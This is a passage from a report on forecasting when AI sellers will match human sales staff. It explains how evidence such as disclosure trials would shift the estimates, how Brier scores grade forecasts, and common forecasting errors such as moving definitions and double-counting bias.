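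For phone selling, the most useful evidence would be a randomized test in which the same AI sells with and without disclosing that it is an AI. If disclosure reduced its sales by only a few percent, the weight on a long delay could fall from one third to one tenth, and the chance of meeting the milestone by 2030 would rise from 44% to 54%. If disclosure halved its sales, the weight could rise to two thirds, and the chance would fall to 31%.

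If an independent trial of web chat counted every visitor and found the AI well behind human staff, the expected wait should at least double. For business sales, the first thing to look for is a company that lets an AI handle whole deals and publishes the AI's win rate across all of them, including those it lost. A higher score on a simulated sales test should change the forecast much less.

### Scoring the forecast

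The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast and a 50% forecast score:

(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

(0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

If it does happen, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 and the 50% forecast still scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the chance they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but a worse score of 0.25 by claiming 90%.

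Chang and colleagues used an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so halving their scores makes them comparable with scores on the 0-to-1 scale. Kokotajlo gives two examples, converted here to the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16, about average for the tournament. One who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time scores 0.065, close to the best forecasters.

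Suppose AI meets the phone milestone in the middle of 2029. The table compares the illustrative forecast with two more confident ones.

| Forecast for 2028, 2030 and 2036 | Score for 2028 | Score for 2030 | Score for 2036 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 44%, 71% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 90%, 99%, 99% | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 2%, 10%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The second forecaster was only about six months too early but scored worse than someone who said 50% for every date. If AI still hadn't met the milestone by the end of 2036, the second forecaster's average score would be 0.92 and the illustrative forecast's would be 0.25.

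We can't tell from one milestone who is a good forecaster, because all three scores depend on a single event. The result also takes years to arrive, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that expert judgment is much worse when feedback is slow or missing. Forecasters can get faster feedback by adding smaller questions, such as whether anyone will publish by the end of 2027 a randomized trial of an AI that sells by phone and discloses that it is an AI.

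### Common errors

Forecasters often change the definition of a milestone after seeing the result. A company that promised an AI phone seller by 2028 might declare success when its AI only qualifies callers and passes them to a person. Once an AI matches typical chat staff, a skeptic might demand that it beat the company's best seller. The simplest check is to give the original wording and the result to someone who knows neither side's opinion and ask whether the AI has reached the milestone.

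Another common error is treating a demonstration as a product. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found AI research at MIT in "explosive growth" in 1974, but a few years later, as Muehlhauser recounts, "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that." The usual sign of this error is a success reported without the number of failures, such as a recording of one excellent sales call. A high average score can also hide failures. In Rox's test, most leading models scored 85% to 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. That gap matters because a quote with the wrong price fails the customer even if the rest of it is right.

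Forecasters can also easily correct twice for the same bias. Suppose a vendor's engineers expect a two-year wait. A forecaster doubles it to four because vendors are optimistic, then gives half the weight to a fivefold delay because self-driving car companies were optimistic too. The second correction lowers the chance of reaching the milestone within four years from 50% to 31%, though it has the same reason as the first. The engineers may also have already added time themselves, as many AI researchers learned to do after the failed forecasts of the 1960s. Writing a reason beside each adjustment makes the repetition easy to spot. In the business forecast, for example, the two-year minimum already covers slow trials, so slow trials can't also justify the weight on a long delay.

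Some forecasters assume a delay like that of self-driving cars even where its causes are absent. A forecaster who adds years only because self-driving cars were late hasn't explained what would delay the AI seller. Few of the causes of the driving delay apply to web chat. Raising the weight on a fivefold delay from one tenth to one half would cut the chance of meeting the web-chat milestone by 2030 from 77% to 58%, with no evidence about selling to support the change.
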